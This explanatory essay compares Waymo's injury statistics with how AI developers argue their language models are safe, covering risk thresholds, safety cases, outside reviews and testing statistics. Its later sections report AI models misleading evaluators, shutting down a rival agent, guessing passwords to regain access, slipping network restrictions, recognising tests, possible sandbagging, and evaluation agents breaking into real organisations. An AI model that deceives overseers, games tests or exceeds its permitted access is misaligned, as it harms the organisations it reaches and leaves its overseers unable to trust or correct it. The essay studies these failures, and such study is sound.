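The two analyses differ most in San Francisco. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most. California's records also make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo (2025) says in its release notes that the state's police data systematically miss crashes that only damage property, and that it stopped displaying comparisons of all police-reported crashes partly for that reason. The missing crashes are probably part of the reason the 35% reduction is unusually small. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figures for San Francisco give a reduction of about 76%.

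The IIHS data also end earlier, in December 2024, so they cover less than a fifth of the miles in Waymo's latest figures.

### Company data and changing software

Others can check Waymo's work, which matters because the company runs the taxis, reports the crashes, supplies the mileage and does the main analysis. NHTSA can investigate a company that reports inaccurately, Waymo publishes the data behind its results, and its researchers have described their methods in peer-reviewed journals. The IIHS study makes it unlikely that Waymo's choice of method explains the difference.

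IIHS's analysis was independent, but it relied on Waymo's mileage and descriptions of its crashes. Companies sometimes withhold safety information. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise over its failure to report the crash fully. But Waymo's figures imply 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. If Waymo's record were actually no better than theirs, the company would have to be hiding more than 800 crashes, many of which would also have left a patient, a police report or an insurance claim.

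Another objection is that Waymo keeps changing its software, so most of the 271.3 million miles are evidence about versions it no longer uses. Waymo replies that researchers commonly group versions together when studying safety technology, and that recent miles make up most of the total. The reduction in injury crashes has also stayed at 82% as the service has grown.

A cumulative average can hide a recent decline in safety, so it is more useful to look at the miles added between editions of the data. Waymo reported 544 fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers in an edition online in March 2026, and 841 fewer in the data to June 2026. If Waymo didn't revise the baseline in between, human drivers would have had about 360 injury crashes over the added miles, and the taxis avoided 297 of them, which is again about 82%. Both editions imply a total of three serious crashes, although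 the number expected from human drivers rose from 38 to 58. There is no sign of a decline in safety, though some recent cases may still be waiting for a police report.

These numbers still cannot show that last week's update is safe. If the taxis drove four million miles in a week, they would have about three injury crashes at their usual rate. An update that doubled the danger would raise this to about five, which could easily be chance. Waymo therefore tests each version before release and keeps a separate safety case for the system. It says the crash data are a check on that process and are not meant to establish whether the taxis are safe enough.

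### Remote staff and empty cars

A Waymo taxi can request information from a remote employee in unusual situations. Critics say the taxis therefore aren't really autonomous. This makes little difference to an injury count, because the safety claim is about the whole service, and remote staff are one of its safeguards.

But the remote staff can make mistakes. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes a taxi that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026, then drove on because a remote employee wrongly confirmed that there were no children. The crash record also depends on how many remote employees Waymo has for each car and how quickly they respond. If Waymo halved the number of these employees, its past crash record would be weaker evidence that the service was still safe.

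Empty taxis are a more serious problem for the comparison, because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be injured. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo taxis involved in crashes were empty, and 25 of those crashes only damaged property. Avoiding injuries because a car is empty is a real benefit, but it doesn't mean that the software drives better.

A Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, so empty seats don't lower the number of crashes that set them off. These crashes were still 95% less frequent than in the human baseline, which means empty seats cannot explain most of Waymo's advantage.

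### Failures that strike many cars at once

Waymo's taxis share the same software, so a fault in one is usually present in many, whereas human drivers make mistakes separately. In April 2026 an empty taxi in San Antonio detected standing water on a fast road and slowed down, but still drove in. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reported that the resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and that regulators estimated all of them had the defect. Shared software also let Waymo send an interim update to every car on the day of the incident.

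The San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when driverless taxis stalled at dead traffic signals, is the clearest case so far. HeadTopics reports that Waymo suspended the service, that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, and that one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes.

Waymo's count would include any collision with a stopped taxi, but not a patient who gets worse while the taxi blocks an ambulance. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* makes this point about a taxi that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays rarely appear in the federal data. Nobody has counted how often human drivers cause them either, so we don't know whether driverless taxis are worse.

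Faults shared across the fleet also weaken the statistics, because the Poisson calculation assumes that crashes happen independently. So far the taxis have avoided about 55 serious crashes. In a fleet of 3,800 cars, a single event that caused a serious crash for one car in 70 would cancel out that benefit. Nothing like this has happened, and most faults would affect only the few cars that met the triggering conditions. But past miles provide little evidence about conditions the fleet has never met, so Waymo needs other evidence that it can cope with them, such as simulated power cuts and drills with the remote staff.

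### Hazards that have not yet hurt anyone

Injury counts are also slow to reveal danger, because a car can repeat a dangerous mistake for months before it hurts anyone. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the company paused these rides in May 2026 after its taxis had driven into construction zones, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed freeway rides in July.

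On 5 November three Waymo taxis entered another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the taxis from the state's freeways on 11 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes the department as calling them an "imminent hazard" because of the workers and equipment in construction zones. Waymo said the incidents there had caused no collisions or injuries, and it restricted freeway driving in other states too.

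Both statements can be true, since a car among road workers is a hazard even if it hits nobody. A count of harm alone would have been zero. The department acted on repeated hazards, and says it will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected them. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo was still working to remedy. The other concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision.

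Driverless taxis have had similar trouble with school buses. US drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo taxis, including one in which a taxi drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo said it had finished updating the software in November 2025, but most of the violations known to NHTSA happened afterwards. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix on 9 November, covering 2,895 vehicles. It is also investigating a January crash in which a taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

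The taxis' injury rate is still lower, and human drivers also pass stopped school buses and drive into roadworks. A fair comparison would need the number of such violations per million miles for both driverless taxis and human drivers, which nobody has published. Until then, regulators have good reason to track hazards as well as injuries, because the taxis can have a low overall injury rate and still keep making one particular mistake around children or road workers.

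### Freeways, snow and other operators

The evidence supports only the claim that Waymo's service has caused far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers on ordinary streets in a few warm cities. Waymo and IIHS both left out freeways, which have fewer junctions but much higher speeds. Nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's taxis avoided were collisions with other vehicles at junctions. The taxis had 15 of these, against 404 expected from human drivers. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. To establish safety on freeways, Waymo would need to count freeway crashes separately and compare them with a freeway baseline.

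The comparison also has no record of how the taxis or human drivers perform in snow, because its cities get almost none. Waymo's new taxi, the Ojai, has equipment meant to cope better with snowy roads, but only miles driven in snow can show how often it crashes there. A good record in Phoenix is a reason to allow a cautious winter trial in a snowy city, but the trial is still needed.

Waymo's record also does not show that other companies' driverless cars are safe. Cruise had 41 crashes in driverless operation that IIHS judged serious enough to report, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the mileage. Tesla's robotaxis lack the lidar that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox use, so they may fail in different conditions. William Riggs, who directs a programme on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best technology has fewer collisions than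 human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the industry as a whole.

### Why the method is hard to apply to language models

Waymo's record is not evidence about language models, even though both kinds of system learn from data. Harm from language models could in principle be counted in the same way, but most of what makes the count possible for taxis is missing.

A driverless taxi does one job, which can reasonably be measured in miles. When a taxi hurts someone, the damaged car and the injured person are usually in the same place, and the company has to report it. Police have also recorded crashes by human drivers for decades. A chatbot answers questions about chest pain, tax and homework, so an average over all its answers would hide the dangerous ones. If it wrongly tells someone with chest pain to wait until Monday, the harm happens later and somewhere else, and the doctor who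 sees the patient may never learn about the conversation.

The human baseline is also unclear. Without the chatbot, the person might have phoned a nurse, searched the web or done nothing, and these carry different risks. Researchers would have to choose one use, such as advice on chest pain, and follow many people who used the chatbot and a similar group who didn't. They would then count the heart attacks that were treated too late in each group. Trials of AI that reads mammograms come closer to this, because the task is narrow and hospitals can record which women later turn out to have cancer.

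## The developers' view: risk is low under stated safeguards

The companies that build the most capable language models worry mainly about harms that nobody can count the way Waymo counts crashes. An epidemic started with an AI-designed virus may never happen, and a company can't wait for several before calculating a rate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore assess risk by what a model can do. Each company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous and tests new models for them. If a model has or might have such an ability, the company adds safeguards and then judges how much risk remains.

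The resulting safety claim usually covers only catastrophes caused by someone misusing the model or by the model acting against its developer's intentions. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, leaves out harm from ordinary mistakes, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

### Thresholds and safeguards

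Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, Anthropic admits that it is hard to be sure whether a model has reached CB-1, and it treats Opus 5 as if it has. Anthropic uses programs to screen conversations as they happen, limits who can get an exemption, pays people who report ways around the protections, and guards against theft of the model. With these measures in place, it considers the risk low but not negligible. Assuming the worst is sensible because the decision to add safeguards then doesn't depend on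 an ambiguous test result.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document covers released models and some models OpenAI uses only internally, if they might get around human oversight. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment, along with lower alert thresholds. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level either.

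The companies also decide who approves a model. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. These bodies can overrule the team that built the model, but they are part of the same company, which wants to sell it.

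METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes earlier policies that set conditions under which a company would stop developing a model. Anthropic has since loosened its policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now relies on risk reports every three to six months, a roadmap of planned safety work, and points at which senior people can veto a large advance in capability. He calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, so the policy's value as a safeguard depends heavily on how the company behaves under pressure.

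### What "very low" and "low" rest on

Anthropic also rates the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend. It is most concerned about models that people rely on heavily and that can access sensitive systems, act on their own, and hide what they are doing. Such a model might sabotage safety research or weaken security, making a later catastrophe more likely.

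In July Anthropic rated this risk as "very low" for Opus 5, though higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview. It reasoned partly that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had the same rating, and showed no more worrying tendencies. Opus 5 also did better than earlier models on most measures in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which tests for bad conduct in simulated situations. On two tests of whether a model can carry out a hidden task unnoticed, it was stealthier than some recent models but less so than Mythos Preview.

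Anthropic also monitored its staff's use of Opus 5 at work, and found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to get into a service without permission. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In one case an early version, accidentally logged out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic judged that in each case the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing aims of its own, and that such behaviour did not pose a significant risk.

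A popular model produces a great many responses, and at a rate of 0.01%, ten million of them would include 1,000 such attempts. The figure also counts only the attempts that the monitors noticed. It is reasonable evidence that the behaviour is uncommon, but it doesn't measure how much damage the worst attempt might do.

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating by one step to "low" in a report covering Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released in September with the same rating, refers back to that report. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese account of the report, Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work, tried to get around the limits of its test environment, and shut down a rival in an experiment where several agents competed in a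 shared workspace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 links the higher rating to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed security incidents involving its models.

Opus 5.5 got the best results so far on the behavioural audit, which covers roughly 2,000 scenarios according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is also much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse. The risk rating got worse while the test scores improved, which is possible because the rating also depends on how much the company trusts its tests and safeguards.

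It does cast doubt on the July rating, though. Anthropic had justified the "very low" rating for Opus 5 largely by comparing it with earlier models, and within a month the company had revised its view of the risk from its models. If each new model's rating is based on the last one's, an error in the first assessment carries over to all of them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, had made a similar complaint about an earlier model, arguing that some of Anthropic's conclusions were more confident than its methods justified. It stressed that this didn't show the model to be unsafe.

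The rating in the September assessment also depends heavily on safeguards, not just on the model. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra protections it applies in normal service. In those tests, the model helped with legitimate security work more often than the other models, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

### When tests stop ruling things out

Developers use some tests to rule out a danger. If a model can't do an easier version of a dangerous task, it presumably can't do the real one. If it passes, developers learn little about whether it could do the real task. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, and developers lose the evidence they were relying on.

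Anthropic uses a set of tasks to test whether a model could automate AI research. One task is to speed up a piece of software, and Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 5 made it 449 times faster and beat the top human thresholds on all but two tasks in the set. Anthropic no longer relies on the results to decide whether a model has reached its threshold for automating AI research.

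Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience with the model. They had used Opus 5 extensively and did not find it close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic's internal measures also showed no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development, though it publishes only some of them. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects that the company is "going on vibes" and shows no sign of fixing the problem. The staff's impressions are useful because staff see the model struggle with long, messy projects that short tests don't include. But outsiders can't check these impressions, and the company has set no threshold at which they would count as a failure.

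The decision on new biological weapons has a similar weakness. On the automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, or slightly better, and Anthropic had already decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2. To show that Opus 5 was weaker, Anthropic cited a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a harmless protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first run and nothing on its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

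Three runs can reveal a weakness but are too few to show how often it occurs. Getting stuck in self-checking is also the kind of fault developers try to remove, because it annoys paying customers. An argument that a model is safe because it is bad at a task needs an expiry date, especially when the developer is trying to make the model better at that task.

### How a safety case is built

A safety case puts all this reasoning in a form that others can check. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, propose that developers use one to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. Developers state a main claim about the system and break it into sub-claims which, if true, make the main claim true. They give evidence for each sub-claim and explain why the evidence supports it. They also have to list rebuttals, which safety engineers call defeaters,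 giving reasons the argument might be wrong.

Take again the hospital where an AI system sets 1,000 drug doses a day and a pharmacist checks them. The top claim is that wrong doses from this system will injure no more than one patient a year on the hospital's adult wards. The hospital divides this into sub-claims that it can test:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Result if true |
|---|---|---|
| The system gets at most one dose in 1,000 wrong | Specialists recheck a large sample of its doses | One wrong dose a day |
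| The pharmacist catches at least 99 in 100 wrong doses | The hospital slips known errors into the queue and counts how many get past her | One missed error every 100 days |
| At most one missed error in ten injures a patient | Records of past dosing errors | One injury every 1,000 days |

One injury every 1,000 days is about one every 2.7 years, so the top claim holds with some margin. The argument is that the hospital can multiply the three rates because the pharmacist checks the system's output and only the errors she misses reach patients. Multiplying them is valid only if the rates describe the same kind of error.

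A reviewer now looks for rebuttals. She points out that the sample contained no patients with failing kidneys, so the hospital narrows the claim and leaves those patients' doses to doctors. She then notices that the errors planted in the queue were obvious, such as a dose ten times too high, while the system's own errors are subtle. If the pharmacist catches only 90% of the subtle errors, one would get through every ten days and a patient would be injured every 100 days. The top claim would then be false, because there would be between three and four injuries a year.

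The hospital could plant more realistic errors and measure again, or add a second check. It also needs to say when the case expires, for instance when the supplier updates the model. Some doubt will remain whatever the hospital does, and a named person with the authority to stop the project should decide whether to accept that doubt.

Anthropic's misalignment reports have a similar structure. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 made three main claims. Two concerned what to expect given earlier models and Anthropic's training methods, and the results of the alignment tests. The third was that the model could not undermine those tests. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that harm from known misalignment would probably be small, and that safeguards would probably stop most of what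 remained.

These claims mostly use words such as "unlikely" where the hospital has numbers. One claim is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects most of what it does and that Anthropic has not noticed. Four weaker claims support this one, and two of them use only the words "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion only if they are independent. These can fail together, as a car's camera and lidar can in fog, because a model that fools one check on its behaviour may well fool the others.

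### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that conflict with its developer's. The company argued that the model was not able to cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had such aims. It did not try to prove that the model's aims were good, which would have been much harder.

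The case makes two claims. The first is that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, meaning a grasp of what it is and of the circumstances it is working in. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, based on its performance in tests. If both claims are right, the conclusion follows even if the model has one of the abilities.

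Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months examining this argument. The six reviewers first read the case separately, then checked its logic step by step and looked for rebuttals. They also made their own list of ways a model inside the company could cause severe harm, so that they would not simply adopt the developer's. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails. In these they tried to show that the system was not safe, to correct for the authors' natural wish to show that it was.

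The reviewers found that the case lacked basic information. It did not define "severe harm", so they had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It was also unclear whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory, which could make it much more capable. The case applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant one research team or all of Google, which has 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search.

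The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses of around $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital placed more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with the right access made a bad change without needing to hide it, and ordinary controls failed to stop it.

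CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, and a company might be better at catching deliberate sabotage by its staff than honest mistakes. But in both cases the damage happened before anyone could step in, so a model with the same access might not need much stealth. If stealth isn't necessary, showing that the model lacks it doesn't help, and the whole case depends on the tests of situational awareness.

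The reviewers thought those tests moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show the behaviour being tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the ability in real use. The company had not shown that the model was trying its best. Situational awareness is also useful in a commercial product, so developers will tend to increase it. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what observation would invalidate it.

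The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to make a decision or had written it as research. They judged it by the standard for a real deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only an exploratory paper. They could criticize the case only because the company had published its reasoning, and they praised it for being more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model. They considered its gaps typical of the field.

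### Where these cases depart from engineering practice

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. The three work at the University of York, which has long researched safety-critical systems. Their main complaint is that much of the AI literature treats a safety case as an argument a developer writes after finishing the model, just before deciding on release. Engineers start a safety case when design begins and maintain it until the system goes out of service.

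They compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers fire birds at an engine to test it, but they consider an aircraft safe because they made a long series of design decisions to reduce the chance of harm and can explain each one, not merely because it didn't crash during testing. For a language model, the equivalent decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to use a training method that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

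Engineers also begin by listing hazards, including minor ones, whereas AI safety cases often begin with catastrophe. One influential definition of catastrophe requires billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a developer that discovers it has given a model the wrong goal has found a hazard only if the expected damage passes such a threshold. A safety engineer would record the error straight away, because a minor failure may have the same cause as a major one.

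They also find fault with the arguments. One published outline uses test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why those tests are enough. The hospital's case would have the same gap if it reported the pharmacist's score without addressing whether the planted errors resembled real ones.

The York authors want someone to take responsibility for any risk that remains. They cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, used a training technique to reduce the rate of scheming in their tests from over 10% to under 1%. A safety engineer would ask who had accepted the remaining risk, and whether the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

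Some of this criticism applies less to the latest documents. Anthropic's August report includes a claim about how the company trained the models and a description of the review done before staff start using a new model internally. The established methods also have limits. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative engineering techniques will be hard to apply to systems as complex and unpredictable as language models, and their example of a better case is an outline without failure rates. Following it would make a developer's reasoning more complete, but wouldn't provide a numerical probability for a risk described as "unlikely".

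Companies may also write safety cases to justify decisions they have already made, a danger engineers call "paper safety". According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The York authors reply that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development. Who is right probably depends on whether a company ever holds back a release because of its safety case.

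### Models that recognise a test

Nearly all these arguments use tests of behaviour, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It can change a model's behaviour without any intent to deceive. A learner driver may take more care because an examiner is in the car, but the examiner then finds out less about how she drives alone.

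Suppose a model would do something harmful in 1% of real situations. Testers running 2,000 realistic scenarios should see this about 20 times. But if the model recognises nine in ten of the scenarios as tests and behaves well in those, the testers will see only about two cases and estimate the rate at 0.1%, ten times too low. If it recognises every test, they will see none. Running 20,000 scenarios of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it, because the testers still wouldn't know how many the model had recognised.

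Ability tests have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Sandbagging would especially weaken a safety case like Google DeepMind's, in which poor results count as evidence that a model is harmless. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging by Opus 5, though a monitor could miss a subtle case.

Anthropic found elevated evaluation awareness in Opus 5, but less than in some other recent models. To make its tests harder to recognise, Anthropic used real computing environments and its own code, and based scenarios on real work sessions where a model would have had a good opportunity to undermine the company. It concluded that evaluation awareness was unlikely to have significantly weakened its overall findings. However, its August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believed.

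Monitoring a model in real use is a partial solution, since there is no test for it to recognise. But real opportunities for serious sabotage are rare, so months of good behaviour may include very few of them. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, as Anthropic does. This is the most independent of the three kinds of evidence because it doesn't rely on what the model does or writes. But the methods are still new, and nobody knows how often they miss something.

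A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of an exercise. Developers therefore can't assume that bad behaviour in a test is harmless, or that a model that behaves well in ordinary use will still do so when it treats its situation as an exercise.

### Agents that reached real systems

Several evaluations went wrong during 2026, which tested the developers' view in practice. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they communicated anyway and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

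Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible four days later, on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

On 30 July, six days after publishing its "very low" rating for Opus 5, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly. The earliest of these evaluations was in April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that one of the models was Mythos 5.

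These incidents are direct evidence against some of the sub-claims about safeguards that a developer's case depends on, such as that a test environment will contain an agent and that monitors will quickly notice if it gets out. They don't refute the rating itself, because they involved other models, happened in tests of hacking ability where the models had instructions to attack something, and caused far less damage than a catastrophe would. In a similar case, Waymo taxis drove into construction zones without hitting anyone, and California's regulator still treated this as a reason to act.

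The developers and some critics disagree about what caused the incidents. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described its incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose list of criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company later retreated from this. Whether the models' goals were misaligned matters less for a safety case than it may seem, because a misconfigured test is a foreseeable human error, and a safeguard that works only when staff make no errors is weak. If the models had also continued after seeing signs that the targets were real, that would be a second problem needing a different solution.

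### How the developers responded

Both companies can point out that they investigated the incidents and published accounts of them. OpenAI also let METR carry out its own investigation, and it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

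In September an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training, and the company paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). This commits the company to having a safety argument before training continues, although OpenAI itself would judge whether the argument was good enough.

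According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. This is better evidence for the developers' approach than any rating, because it shows that a bad test result can stop the release of a valuable product.

Outsiders are also getting more access. Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. METR and another outside group, Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its own tests, which should help it catch the kinds of failure it had missed.

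On 20 October METR published the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examines the misalignment argument in Anthropic's August report. Mowshowitz summarises it as questioning the method while agreeing that the risk is low. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the conclusion followed from the evidence but could not check the evidence itself. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say its comments did not change their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for independent evaluators, and expect different terms next time.

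## How much testing a given failure rate requires

Words such as "low" or "unlikely" are too vague to show how many patients a system may injure. A hospital can estimate the failure rate by running the system many times and counting the failures. The lower the rate it wants to show, the more trials it needs, and a short calculation gives the minimum.

### The rule of three

Suppose each answer a system gives has the same chance *p* of being harmful, independently of the others. The probability that *n* answers are all harmless is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 answers will find no harmful ones about 37% of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence that the failure rate is any lower than that. With 3,000 answers, the chance of a clean result drops to about 5%.

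By convention, testers look for the failure rate *p* at which *n* trials would produce no failures 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because any higher rate would have produced no failures less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

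The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, so a perfect system gets the same bound as a system that fails once in a million trials and happens not to fail during the test. The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole test many times, the bound would be lower than the true failure rate at most 5% of the time.

Most real systems fail occasionally during a long test. The Poisson distribution, which Waymo uses for its crash counts, extends the rule to these cases. If a test would produce *m* failures on average, the chance of seeing exactly *k* is e⁻ᵐ*m*ᵏ/*k*!. Testers find the *m* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures is 5%. For one failure, solving e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*) = 0.05 gives about 4.7. Dividing this *m* by the number of trials gives the upper bound on the failure rate.

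| Failures seen | Highest expected number still compatible with the result | Trials needed to show a rate below one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 170,000 |

(The upper limit for Waymo's three serious crashes was 8.8 and not 7.8 because that interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, whereas a one-sided bound puts the whole 5% at the top.)

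Testers should choose the number of trials in advance. A developer whose system fails once in 30,000 trials could extend the test to 47,000 trials, then to 63,000 after another failure. Each extension gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck, so the real confidence is below 95%.

### From one in 10,000 to one in a billion

Supporting a claim that a chatbot gives harmful advice about chest pain at most once in 10,000 answers requires checking 30,000 answers and finding none harmful. This is feasible, because a doctor who took two minutes to judge each answer would finish in 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work.

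But a chatbot that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail this test. Even one with half the allowed failure rate, or one harmful answer in 20,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about one in 134,000, roughly a thirteenth of the limit. A longer test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject good systems, but it costs more to run.

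For the most critical aircraft systems, engineers want fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Even 1,000 machines running day and night would take about 340 years, so this test is infeasible, unlike the chatbot test.

### Deaths on the road

Road deaths fall between these two cases. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by this rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about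 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

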